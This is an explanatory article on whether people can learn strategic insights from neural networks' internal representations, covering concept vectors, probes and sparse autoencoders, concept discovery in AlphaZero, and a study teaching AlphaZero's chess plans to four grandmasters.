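# Strategic insight from the learned representations of AI systems

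## What a learned representation is, and what would count as a new insight

A learned representation is the pattern of numbers that a trained neural network uses internally to encode an input. A chess network turns the position into such a pattern before it scores the possible moves, and a network that reads medical scans does the same with each image before it outputs a diagnosis. Several such systems are superhuman, meaning that they are better than the best people at a defined task, though they can still make errors. Their success suggests that their representations may contain knowledge that experts lack. If so, people might be able to extract that knowledge, learn it and make better decisions themselves. Researchers have looked for it in programs for chess, Go and poker, in pure mathematics, in medicine, in judges' decisions and in language models. Most of their tools come from interpretability,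 the study of what a network's internals represent and how they produce its output.

People usually benefit from a superhuman system by letting it make decisions. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) argue that people should also learn from it. A program that diagnoses cancer more accurately than doctors is already useful, but doctors who understood the reasons for its diagnoses could combine them with their own knowledge and perhaps discover more.

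### From input to activations

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function (Freiesleben 2023, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*). A common choice of function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose that a layer of two neurons receives the numbers 2, 1 and 4. The first neuron has the weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25, so its sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and it outputs 1. The second has the weights −1, 0.5 and 0.25, so its sum is −2 + 0.5 + 1 = −0.5 and it outputs 0. The pair (1, 0) is the layer's activations for that input. The next layer takes those numbers as its own input, and so on until the last layer, which outputs the network's answer, such as a score for each kind of animal or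 each legal move.

A learning algorithm sets the network's weights. It compares the network's output with a target, works out which way to shift each weight to reduce the error, shifts them all slightly, and repeats this over many examples. The targets can be labels supplied by people or, in self-play, the results of games the system played against itself. Engineers choose the layout of the network and the training procedure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers don't need to understand the mechanisms that training produces, and in almost all cases they don't understand them.

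A neural network can learn an odd way to solve a simple problem. Researchers trained a small one on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry, but the network learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which rewrites quantities as combinations of waves. The researchers could print every activation from the start, but they didn't know what the numbers represented and worked out the method only afterwards.

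### Concept vectors, probes and sparse autoencoders

A concept vector is a direction in a network's activations that stands for one concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced the technique in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), using stripes as an example. They collect photographs of striped things and random photographs, run both sets through an image network, and record one layer's activations for each picture. Then they fit the boundary that best separates the two groups. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to that boundary. If a layer had only two neurons, and striped pictures clustered around (5, 4) while the others clustered just as tightly around (1, 2), the vector for stripes would point along (4, 2), so both neurons would contribute to it and neither would be "the stripe neuron".

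The same vector gives a way to ask whether stripes matter to the network's answer "zebra". Write *h* for the zebra score as a function of the layer's activations *a*, and *v* for the concept vector scaled to length one. The sensitivity is then

S = ∇h(a) · v,

the rate at which the zebra score changes when the activations move a little in the direction of stripes. Kim and colleagues compute it for every zebra photograph and report the fraction for which S is positive. Any two piles of pictures will produce some vector, including two piles of junk, so they repeat the procedure with typically 500 different random piles and keep a concept only if the fraction differs reliably from one half. That guards against noise. It does not guard against a badly chosen pile: if basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, Freiesleben notes, the "basketball" vector may really be a vector for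 orange.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. To find out whether a chess network encodes check, a researcher labels a few thousand positions "check" or "no check", trains the probe to predict the label from the activations alone, and tests it on new positions. A linear probe yields a concept vector, so the two tools overlap. Kim and her collaborators have searched in this way for a range of human chess concepts in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess purely by self-play. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes how they found where in the network, and when in training, such concepts appear. Ordinary probing cannot find an idea that nobody has had, because researchers can only label what people can already recognise.

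Researchers use sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, because single neurons rarely stand for one thing. Freiesleben discusses a neuron in an image network that is most active for pictures that seem to contain cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a layer's activations into many features, few of them active at once, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from those features. Ideally, cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies would each get their own feature, and a person could look through the features for anything unfamiliar.

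In practice, the results fall somewhat short of that. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, with a version rebuilt from 16 million features, the model did no better than one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The model had been relying on information that the features left out. The features also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on chat transcripts had a good feature for refusing harmful requests, which those trained on general text lacked. All three tools also look for concepts as directions in activation space. Many concepts do seem to take that form, but there is evidence that in some models not all do, so failing to find a concept is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

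### Do networks have concepts at all?

Labeling a direction "stripes" assumes that the network has something that matches the human concept. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, count among the basic misconceptions of explainable AI the belief that networks trained only to sort images or complete sentences will happen to learn human concepts. They give several reasons. Common training methods are designed to discourage reliance on any single neuron. Even when a neuron in a bird classifier responds to wings, removing it barely changes the predictions. People share concepts partly because they have to talk to one another, which a classifier does not have to do. Simple tasks also offer shortcuts, which are cues that predict the answer in the training data but are not what people want the system to learn. For example, one well-known classifier told huskies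 from wolves by the snow in the background.

These points are good, but they count against different claims. The wing neuron is evidence against the idea that single neurons store concepts, but a direction spread over thousands of neurons can survive the loss of any one. The point about communication is weaker for language models, which are trained on text that people wrote to communicate. Networks cannot be learning only shortcuts, because engineers routinely adapt a network trained on one set of images to a different task with little new data. That would not work if the network had learned only the quirks of its first dataset.

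Freiesleben's own longer review concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. The evidence for non-human concepts includes adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's answer. Faint noise, for example, can make a network label a panda as a gibbon. Some of the features behind such errors are reliable. A typical knit texture predicts sweaters even in new photographs, though people don't go by it. Freiesleben speculates that the useful concepts people don't use probably outnumber the ones they do. If the doubt about *human* concepts in networks is right, the search for unfamiliar ones becomes more interesting but also harder, since Freiesleben and König question whether people will ever understand them. Both works rely heavily on evidence from image classifiers, so it remains open whether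 their conclusions apply to game-playing systems.

Schut and colleagues avoid the dispute with a practical definition. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing superfluous. In their example, someone who has grasped what a beak is can use that knowledge to pick out birds. The test for a concept is then whether it transfers, meaning that another program or person can learn it and perform better as a result. Many philosophers would require more of a concept, but answering the question requires a test that a proposed concept can fail in an experiment.

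### What machines represent and people do not

A network can make a superhuman decision without containing a concept that people lack. Schut and colleagues separate three possible sources of such decisions: computing power, new reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. Older chess engines relied on computing power. They judged positions by rules that came from human players, and they won because they examined vastly more variations than a person can. The clock-arithmetic network is better described as a new use of old knowledge, since mathematicians had long known the Fourier transform, although its use for addition was surprising.

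Clear examples of a missing concept are much harder to find. Sharkey and colleagues point to protein folding, where networks can predict a molecule's shape from its sequence and people cannot. They argue that a system that outperforms human-designed tools in a science probably represents something about the world that people do not yet know. That is plausible, but strong performance could also come from a great deal of fast calculation with existing concepts. These explanations are especially hard to separate for AlphaZero, which combines a network with a tree search through possible moves and replies. Either part may be the reason a surprising move is strong.

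Much of this work uses a picture from Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. In a 2022 keynote, summarised by AIhub, she described two overlapping spaces, M for what machines represent and H for what humans represent. The overlap, M∩H, would include the concept of check in chess. H−M is what only humans represent, and M−H is what only machines represent. She placed in M−H move 37 of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which commentators found very strange and which helped decide the game. In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) compared the gap between human and machine representations to the Korean word *jeong*, an affection that is more than liking but less than love and that only grows with time. A foreigner can come to understand it, but has to learn a good deal about Korea to do so.

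Kim also described what happens when researchers ignore M−H. For years they explained image networks with heat maps of the supposedly important pixels, assuming that people would recognise the reasons when they saw them. In 2018 she and her colleagues scrambled the weights of a trained network, which made its predictions random, and found that the new maps were virtually indistinguishable from the old ones.

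Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that even concepts that seem to lie in the overlap of M and H will differ on close inspection, so a neuron that tracks whether a text is positive or negative would track only something like the human concept of sentiment. It is also unclear whose knowledge counts towards H. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, so a single eccentric expert could remove concepts from M−H. Experiments have to use a narrower standard, such as the strongest living players or the record of their games. Move 37's place in M−H is also less certain than its fame suggests. Hewitt and colleagues concede that the general concept behind it is still not understood, and Kim says that people can perhaps explain the move in pages of detail but cannot generalise it.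 The move is good evidence that AlphaGo decided differently from people, but nobody has yet identified the idea that is supposed to lie behind it.

One could also doubt that M−H will last, since larger models might converge on human understanding. Hewitt and colleagues answer that a machine which goes past human ability should widen the gap. They largely grant another objection, that existing words suffice because a long enough description can capture any concept. But they reply that a concept without a short name is hard to discuss or combine with others, as houses would be if we had to describe one afresh each time it came up. Granting this objection matters little for finding new insights, because a pattern that people can describe in existing words may still be one that nobody had noticed.

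*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. When one falls, the other should rise. Then the traveller dives into the ocean and gets closer to both. The traveller lacks the concept of depth, and the first sign of this is a contradiction between concepts they trusted. Parisini and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement that compares known concepts with features from a sparse autoencoder, weighted by how much each matters to the task. In 50 simulations of each geometry, the measurement distinguished a round Earth from a flat one, while a plain comparison of directions did not. The demonstration is artificial, but it suggests that researchers may be able to detect a gap in H before anyone can name the missing concept.

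### Four questions to put to any case

Claims that a network has taught people something tend to run together several claims that need separate evidence. Four questions pull them apart.

1. Present: can researchers read the pattern off the network's activations?
2. Used: does the decision change when they change the pattern?
3. New: did people lack it?
4. Useful: do people who learn it decide better?

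A unit in an image network can respond to airplanes without contributing much to recognising them, as a case reviewed by Freiesleben shows. Researchers matched the units of a network called ResNet to objects that people had outlined in photographs, and linked up to 37 units to "airplane". A match required only a 4 per cent overlap between the unit's response and the outlined region. When a follow-up study removed units that matched a concept, accuracy on the affected class fell by about 8 per cent on average, though by half in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that ResNet would still recognise airplanes fairly well without all 37 units, but this is an extrapolation.

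Looking at an explanation is a poor substitute for this kind of intervention. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment with captioned pictures, such as a photograph of a cab with the word "cab" under it. The experimenters trained some models to rely on the caption and others on the object, then asked 50 people to identify which each model used. With heat maps, 52 per cent answered correctly, about the rate expected from guessing, while with concept-vector scores almost everyone did.

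A model can also use a concept to a greater or lesser degree, and a concept that matters to a decision may explain little of it. Yeh and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that reports whether a string of random zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Every digit affects the answer, but someone who knows all but one of them can still only guess it.

A network may rely on a pattern that people already know, as when Kim and colleagues found that image networks use red to recognise fire engines. A pattern can also be present in the network, used by it and new to people without being useful to them. In the clock arithmetic example, the network used the wave method, which surprised the researchers, but learning that method will not make a person better at adding hours. Usefulness can be established only by teaching people the pattern and measuring their decisions before and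 after, preferably in comparison with others who practised for as long without it. Players may also improve by copying a program's moves when nobody has identified a pattern in its network. The improvement is then real, but its source is unknown.

Not every insight that passes all four is strategic. Recognizing stripes in a picture is not, and neither is finding a marker of disease in a scan until a doctor bases a course of treatment on it. Schut and colleagues distinguish static concepts, which appear in a single situation (a car is on the highway), from dynamic ones, which appear only over a sequence of situations. They look for concepts that give rise to a plan, a deliberate series of actions with intermediate aims. An insight is strategic in this sense when it guides such a plan over many steps. Hard cases usually also involve an opponent who can reply to the plan or facts that the planner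 cannot see. Strategic insights are difficult to verify because the benefit arrives late and a different reply from an opponent might have removed it.

Kim gives the example of a position in which AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. Chess players count a queen as nine points and the other two pieces together as six, so people almost never make this trade unless it brings an immediate gain, such as checkmate. AlphaZero instead gained long-term control of the board and provoked weaknesses in Black's position. Grandmasters who studied the sequence could see its purpose in hindsight.

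## Finding unfamiliar chess concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without human games and went on to beat top players and older engines, so it is a good place to look for ideas that people lack. Chess also has an unusually full record of what people know, because players have recorded their games for centuries. A researcher who finds an odd idea in AlphaZero can check it against that record.

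### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero's network receives a position, the positions just before it, and details such as castling rights. It outputs a probability for every possible move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end. The tree search then tries moves and replies, runs the network again on the resulting positions, and revises the move probabilities as it goes. A move with a low initial probability can become the top choice if the search finds that it leads to good positions.

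Training feeds the results of the search back into the network. AlphaZero plays against itself and stores, for each position, the search's move probabilities and the final result of the game. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network to predict both. As the network improves, so does the search, which then supplies better targets. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied networks that had gone through up to a million such adjustments, or training steps, each based on 4,096 positions. The main body of the network is a stack of 20 blocks. Each block adds a correction to the numbers it receives and passes on the sum. Two small output stages turn the last block's activations into the move probabilities and the value.

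### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, wanted to know whether AlphaZero had learned familiar chess concepts on its own. They wrote each concept as a function that turns a position into a number. For the bishop pair, the function gives 1 if the side to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. For mobility, it scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Many of the functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine that judges positions using rules written by people, and the researchers added 116 of their own.

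The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and recorded AlphaZero's activations for each. They trained a separate linear probe for every concept at every block, and repeated this for networks saved at different stages of training. A probe can sometimes predict a concept from the raw board alone, so they also ran probes on the input and on a network with random weights. If accuracy is high only in the trained network, training must have made the concept easier to read from its activations.

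Many concepts could be decoded from the network with probes, and many appeared at about the same point in training. Probe accuracy often stayed low until around 32,000 training steps and then rose fast. Within the network, it usually climbed over the first ten blocks and then levelled off. The change during training also showed in AlphaZero's play, with the 32,000-step version winning all 100 games against the 16,000-step version. Kramnik, who studied these games before seeing any probe results, judged that the earlier version had only a crude understanding of what the pieces were worth.

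One probe predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position, and its largest errors included 12 positions where its prediction was far too favourable to White. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore such a capture, because separate code follows exchanges to their end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network apparently has to anticipate the capture itself. The network therefore seems to do a little looking ahead of its own, which makes AlphaZero's knowledge harder to separate from its calculation.

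To see which of these concepts relate to the network's evaluation, McGrath and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicted AlphaZero's value output from six Stockfish concepts. Material and space had substantial weight from 2,000 training steps onwards, while king safety, threats and mobility had little before 32,000. The weight of imbalance, a score for the particular mix of pieces on each side, stayed close to zero. Probes could detect imbalance in the early blocks but not in the last one, so it seems to be present in the network without directly affecting the evaluation. This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not change anything inside the network to test whether its output would change.

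AlphaZero's range of opening moves narrowed during training, while the human range widened over the centuries. In the oldest recorded games, people nearly always opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, whereas AlphaZero began by treating all first moves alike. Its preferences also varied between training runs. In an opening called the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies on the third move that many players today consider equally good. Two runs gave one of them, the Berlin defence, 93 and 89 per cent of the probability. Two others, from different random starting points, gave the Berlin less than 8 per cent and the other reply nearly all the rest. So a trained network's strong preference can be due to chance. The same could be true of a concept, so it is worth checking whether a new one found in a single network also appears in another.

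Probes find only concepts that people can already label, so they leave a large part of AlphaZero unexamined. Their accuracy usually levels off halfway through the network, so the later blocks must be selecting moves or computing things the probes don't test for. McGrath and colleagues looked for those things with a method that splits activations into additive parts without labels, but most of the parts it found in the later blocks remained unexplained.

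### Extracting a vector without a label

Several of the same researchers then looked for concepts that no one had written down. They described their method in the 2023 preprint on the human–AI knowledge gap, and *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives the peer-reviewed account. The method uses the comparisons AlphaZero makes during its search. When it chooses one line of play over others, there may be a reason that also applies in other positions.

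Schut and colleagues began by looking for positions that were likely to involve advanced ideas. They took two versions of AlphaZero whose ratings differed by 75 points on the Elo scale used in competitive chess, so the stronger should score about 61 per cent of the points against the weaker. They then kept the positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions preferred different moves. In the preprint, they report 3,974 such positions from 1,308 games, or about three per game. The different preferences probably reflect something AlphaZero learned late, but that could be an idea every grandmaster already knows.

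For each position, the researchers ran the search and paired the line it chose with lines it had valued less or visited less often. They dropped pairs whose lines the search had rated about equally, since the choice between those may have been arbitrary. For the remaining pairs, the method allows for the chosen line being better either because it brings about more of something, such as active pieces, or because it avoids something, such as the loss of a piece.

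Take the case where the chosen line has more of the concept. Write z⁺ for one layer's activations at some step of the chosen line and z⁻ for the activations at the same step of a rejected line. The method looks for a vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sizes of v's entries. Minimising that sum pushes most of the entries to zero, in keeping with the idea that a concept contains nothing superfluous. For a concept that the chosen line avoids, the inequality points the other way.

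As written, this problem has a useless solution in which every entry of v is zero. Both sides of the inequality are then zero, so the condition holds, and no vector has a smaller sum. The equations in the preprint and the journal version do not exclude this solution. The usual remedy is to require v · z⁺ to exceed v · z⁻ by at least some fixed amount, called a margin. The actual computation must have included a margin or something equivalent, because it returned usable vectors.

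Suppose that a layer has only two neurons, with activations z⁺ = (3, 1) in the chosen line and z⁻ = (1, 2) in the rejected one, and that the margin is 1. The difference is (2, −1), so v = (v₁, v₂) must satisfy 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1. The solution whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values is v = (0.5, 0), with a sum of 0.5. It gives the chosen line a score of 1.5 and the rejected line 0.5. Using the second neuron alone would require v = (0, −1), which doubles the sum. If a second step is added with activations (2, 3) in the chosen line and (2, 1) in the rejected one, the first neuron's activation is the same in both, so v must also use the second neuron, and the solution becomes (0.75, 0.5).

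Real layers are far larger. The main one Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 neurons, while a line of play supplies only a handful of comparisons. They add more from rejected lines that branch off later, but a chosen line of ten positions still gives at most about 50 inequalities. With so few inequalities and so many entries to adjust, some vector will nearly always fit, whether or not the lines differ by anything worth calling a concept. Deciding whether a vector represents a concept therefore depends mostly on later checks.

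Schut and colleagues work out what a vector v stands for by finding other positions in which the chosen line scores higher along v than a rejected one at every step. They call these positions prototypes. In one of them, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 and begins to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one by which AlphaZero keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

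They also fitted a graph that connects the new vectors to labelled human and Stockfish concepts. The weight of a link depends on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The graph shows which known concepts an unfamiliar vector is related to, though they offer it only as a starting point.

### Filtering out the useless and the familiar

Many of the vectors apply to only one position or stand for ideas that players already have. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether a weaker network could learn from a concept's prototypes. They chose as the student the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the full network on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions, so that it could play chess but presumably lacked the concept. They trained the student to match the full network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes,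 then counted how often it chose the same move as the full network on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

For comparison, they trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. For a student taken after 16,000 training steps, the prototypes worked much better than the random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student reached a level on the concept's test positions that self-play would have needed 10,000 to 250,000 steps to reach.

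However, the students that trained on prototypes also did better on *random* test positions than the students that had trained on random positions. This is surprising if the prototypes teach one specific idea. That idea may be useful in all kinds of positions, but the prototypes could also be better training examples in general, because the right move is harder to find and so more informative about good play. The test shows that the prototypes contain something worth learning, but not whether it is a single concept.

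A concept can pass this test and still be old news to people. So Schut and colleagues compared each surviving vector with two sets of activations, one from AlphaZero's games and one from grandmasters' games. They ran both sets of positions through AlphaZero's network and worked out, for each set, the directions that account for most of its activations. Then they rebuilt the concept vector as well as they could from the leading k directions of each set. The novelty score is

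error with directions from human games − error with directions from AlphaZero's games.

Suppose the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), the leading direction in human games is (1, 0), and the leading direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). The human direction can reproduce only the 0.6, which leaves a squared error of 0.64. AlphaZero's direction reproduces the 0.8 and leaves an error of 0.36. The score is the difference, 0.28, so the concept fits AlphaZero's games better. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates. Out of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 passed the teaching test and 17 or 18 passed both tests.

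### New concepts, or only different positions?

Schut and colleagues also have broader evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games don't. They took 17,184 positions from each set of games, recorded the activations, and calculated their rank, which is the number of independent directions among them. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3) have rank 2, because the last is the sum of the other two. Schut and colleagues treat the rank as an informal stand-in for the number of concepts.

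| Where in the network | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

Schut and colleagues searched for new concepts in two layers of AlphaZero's network. At layer 19, the last in the main body of the network, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games, a difference of about 5 per cent. At layer 23, in the part that outputs moves, AlphaZero's games span 227 more.

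Schut and colleagues argue that more varied positions don't explain the larger span of AlphaZero's games. AlphaZero may reach different positions from humans, partly because its games are longer, but more varied positions should also give its games a higher rank at the input, and their rank there is slightly lower.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because two sets of positions can have the same rank at the input and very different ranks deeper in the network for reasons unrelated to concepts. For example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a set of rank 2, and so do (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A layer that replaces negative numbers with zero leaves the first set unchanged, but it turns both inputs in the second set into (0, 0), which reduces that set's rank to 0.

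There is also some reason to expect a gap in rank even if people had nothing to learn from AlphaZero. The network trained on its own games, not people's, so it may well draw finer distinctions among the kinds of position it met in training. The rank is also a crude measure. It counts a direction that appears faintly in a few positions as much as one that dominates the layer. It also doesn't show whether the directions from human games lie within the span of those from AlphaZero's, and grandmasters' games might have hundreds of directions of their own.

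Better controls could settle some of this. Researchers could match the two sets of positions for game length and remaining pieces, or repeat the comparison with games by another engine of similar strength. They could also encode all the positions with a second, separately trained AlphaZero to see whether the gap depends on the network. If the gap remained under all these controls, the case for new concepts would be much stronger.

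The novelty score avoids part of the problem because it compares particular directions instead of counting them, but it also depends on positions. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the score reflects what comes up in grandmasters' games, which is not quite the same as what grandmasters know. A player may understand an idea well but rarely use it because opponents avoid the positions where it works. Testing strong players on the prototypes is more direct, and the four grandmasters who later studied them solved a larger share of such puzzles afterwards.

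### Does AlphaZero use these directions?

Only an intervention in the network can show whether AlphaZero uses such a vector. In their preprint, Schut and colleagues amplify a concept vector inside the network and look at the effect on its choice of moves. However, they ran this test on puzzle themes that people had already labelled, not on the new concepts. Success on known themes supports the method in general but cannot show that any particular unfamiliar vector influences a move.

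The evidence that AlphaZero uses the new concepts is indirect. The vectors come from lines that AlphaZero chose, and students that trained on the prototypes chose its moves more often. Both would also be true if a vector were only correlated with the real cause of AlphaZero's choices. For instance, active pieces and attacking chances often increase together, so a vector for one would separate many of the same lines as a vector for the other. The natural next experiment would be to amplify the new vectors and check whether AlphaZero then plays the corresponding plans more often.

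Like ordinary concept vectors, the new ones can capture only concepts that correspond to a single direction. Schut and colleagues call it a strong assumption that concepts are encoded this way. They defend it by citing the success of linear methods in other networks, but accept that they may miss some concepts.

A linear method can miss some chess concepts. For example, suppose each side has one bishop left. Players care a great deal about whether the two bishops move on squares of the same colour, because endgames with opposite-coloured bishops are often drawn. Let one neuron output 1 if White's bishop moves on light squares and 0 if it moves on dark ones, and let another neuron do the same for Black's bishop. The bishops are opposite-coloured at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and same-coloured at (0, 0) and (1, 1). No vector gives both opposite-coloured cases a higher score than both same-coloured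 ones. For the opposite-coloured cases to score higher than (0, 0), both entries of the vector have to be positive, but then (1, 1) gets the highest score. A later layer could compute the answer and store it as its own direction, where the method could find it, but nothing guarantees that the network does this.

The method can still show that AlphaZero has some concepts that people lack, because missing the nonlinear ones doesn't affect those it finds. But assuming that concepts are linear seriously limits any estimate of AlphaZero's total knowledge.

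### Other game-playing networks

Like AlphaZero, a different kind of chess network has later layers that are hard to explain. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a grandmaster-strength transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million adjustable numbers. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre and secure outposts for knights, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. They conclude that the network drifts towards alien representations.

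The deeper layers might instead have dropped information that the network no longer needs once it is close to choosing a move, much as imbalance fades from AlphaZero's last block, or they might keep the information in a form that the detectors miss. A drop in accuracy for known concepts suggests where to look for unknown ones, but it is weak evidence that any exist.

A tool for finding unfamiliar concepts is hard to judge on a network for which nobody knows the right answer. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a game simple enough that they knew what a good player must represent. The player sorts coloured shapes into four buckets. One of two hidden rules decides which bucket is right for each shape, the two rules never give the same bucket for a shape, and the player learns only whether the game accepts or rejects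 a move. The sensible strategy is to try a move that fits one rule and switch to the other rule if the game rejects the move. Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a small transformer that had learned this strategy.

Some of the features were easy to interpret. One was active when the network opened by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time because it is correct under only one of the rules. That feature seems to stand for a tentative first guess, which is part of a strategy and not just a fact about the board. Tan and colleagues also picked out, for each bucket, the features that were each at least 80 per cent precise. Together these features covered every decision to use that bucket, but when any of them was active, the network was using the bucket only about half the time. Tan and colleagues had also trained the autoencoder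 partly to predict the network's moves, which helped it to find features connected with behaviour. And they matched features to shapes and buckets that they had named in advance, whereas nobody has such a list for unfamiliar ideas in chess.

Another approach avoids hidden activations. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) had a program learn chess tactics as logical rules, using a vocabulary that people had written. In that vocabulary, a fork is a move after which the moved piece attacks two different squares with enemy pieces on them. From 1,297 positions and moves in beginners' games, the program learned rules that imitated beginners better than random play did. Anyone who knows the vocabulary can read these rules without having to interpret a vector, but the program can only combine ideas that people already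 have. It could still find a combination that nobody had noticed, though one learned from beginners' games is unlikely to surprise a grandmaster. Krishnan and colleagues have not yet measured whether the rules help anyone play better.

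## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters

A weaker network learned from Schut and colleagues' prototypes by going through them dozens of times, but a person has to work out the idea from a handful of positions. The researchers therefore tested whether four of the world's best players would find AlphaZero's moves more often after studying some of its plans.

### Solve, study, solve again

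All four players are current or former world champions, though not all of them won the main classical title. Schut and colleagues place them in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally ranked players. The user jk_182 on the chess site Lichess names them in the post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* (2024) as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had co-written the earlier study of human concepts in AlphaZero, so he already knew AlphaZero's style.

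In the first phase, each player chose a move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The puzzles were the concepts' prototypes. In the second phase, the players saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase.

Chess coaches also teach with sets of puzzles on a theme, such as sacrifices. Here, though, nobody told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated or explained AlphaZero's moves in words. Schut and colleagues left out explanations because they might have been wrong. They write that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this seems to count the first set twice, since three phases of 12 puzzles make 36 and three of 16 make 48. Each player therefore learned from AlphaZero's solutions to only 12 or 16 positions.

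| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 to 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33 to 58 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25 to 42 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38 to 47 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 25 to 47 |

The totals and percentages are calculated from the counts in the journal article. The article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits a final score of 7 out of 16 but not 7 out of 15. Either way, that player solved only one more puzzle than before.

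Nearly half of the 11 extra solutions came from the first player, who had solved nothing at the start. Part of that gain may reflect bad luck in the first phase, since a score of zero can't get worse. Luck should tend to even out across the group, because the researchers did not select players or concepts for low first scores. The other three players also improved, from solving about a third of their puzzles to solving about half.

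Between them, the players studied 13 concepts. After the lesson, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which would make the gain about seven times the variation typically expected by chance.

That standard error looks too small. Scores could change only by whole puzzles, and the least scattered pattern that fits the reported results is five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three concepts with no change and two losses of one. Even this pattern has a standard error of about 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 times its standard error. Luck alone would seldom produce that, but it is much weaker evidence than the article implies. A cruder check counts only the direction of each change. Scores rose on eight of the ten concepts where they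 changed, and ten coin tosses give at least eight heads about one time in 18.

### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

Schut and colleagues describe one concept at length. The player who studied it solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

In one of the first four puzzles, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural square that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead, Black drives it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then goes to e3. The position is the same as if the bishop had gone to e3 at once, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

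Whether a later sacrifice works depends on that one square. Black castles, which puts the king behind the pawn. The players exchange knights, and White's queen captures a pawn in the centre. Black then moves another knight, so that the bishop behind it attacks the queen. White ignores the threat and captures the knight. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop.

White has given up the queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, or nine points for seven by the usual count. With Black's pawn on h6, the black king is vulnerable and White has the better position. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing.

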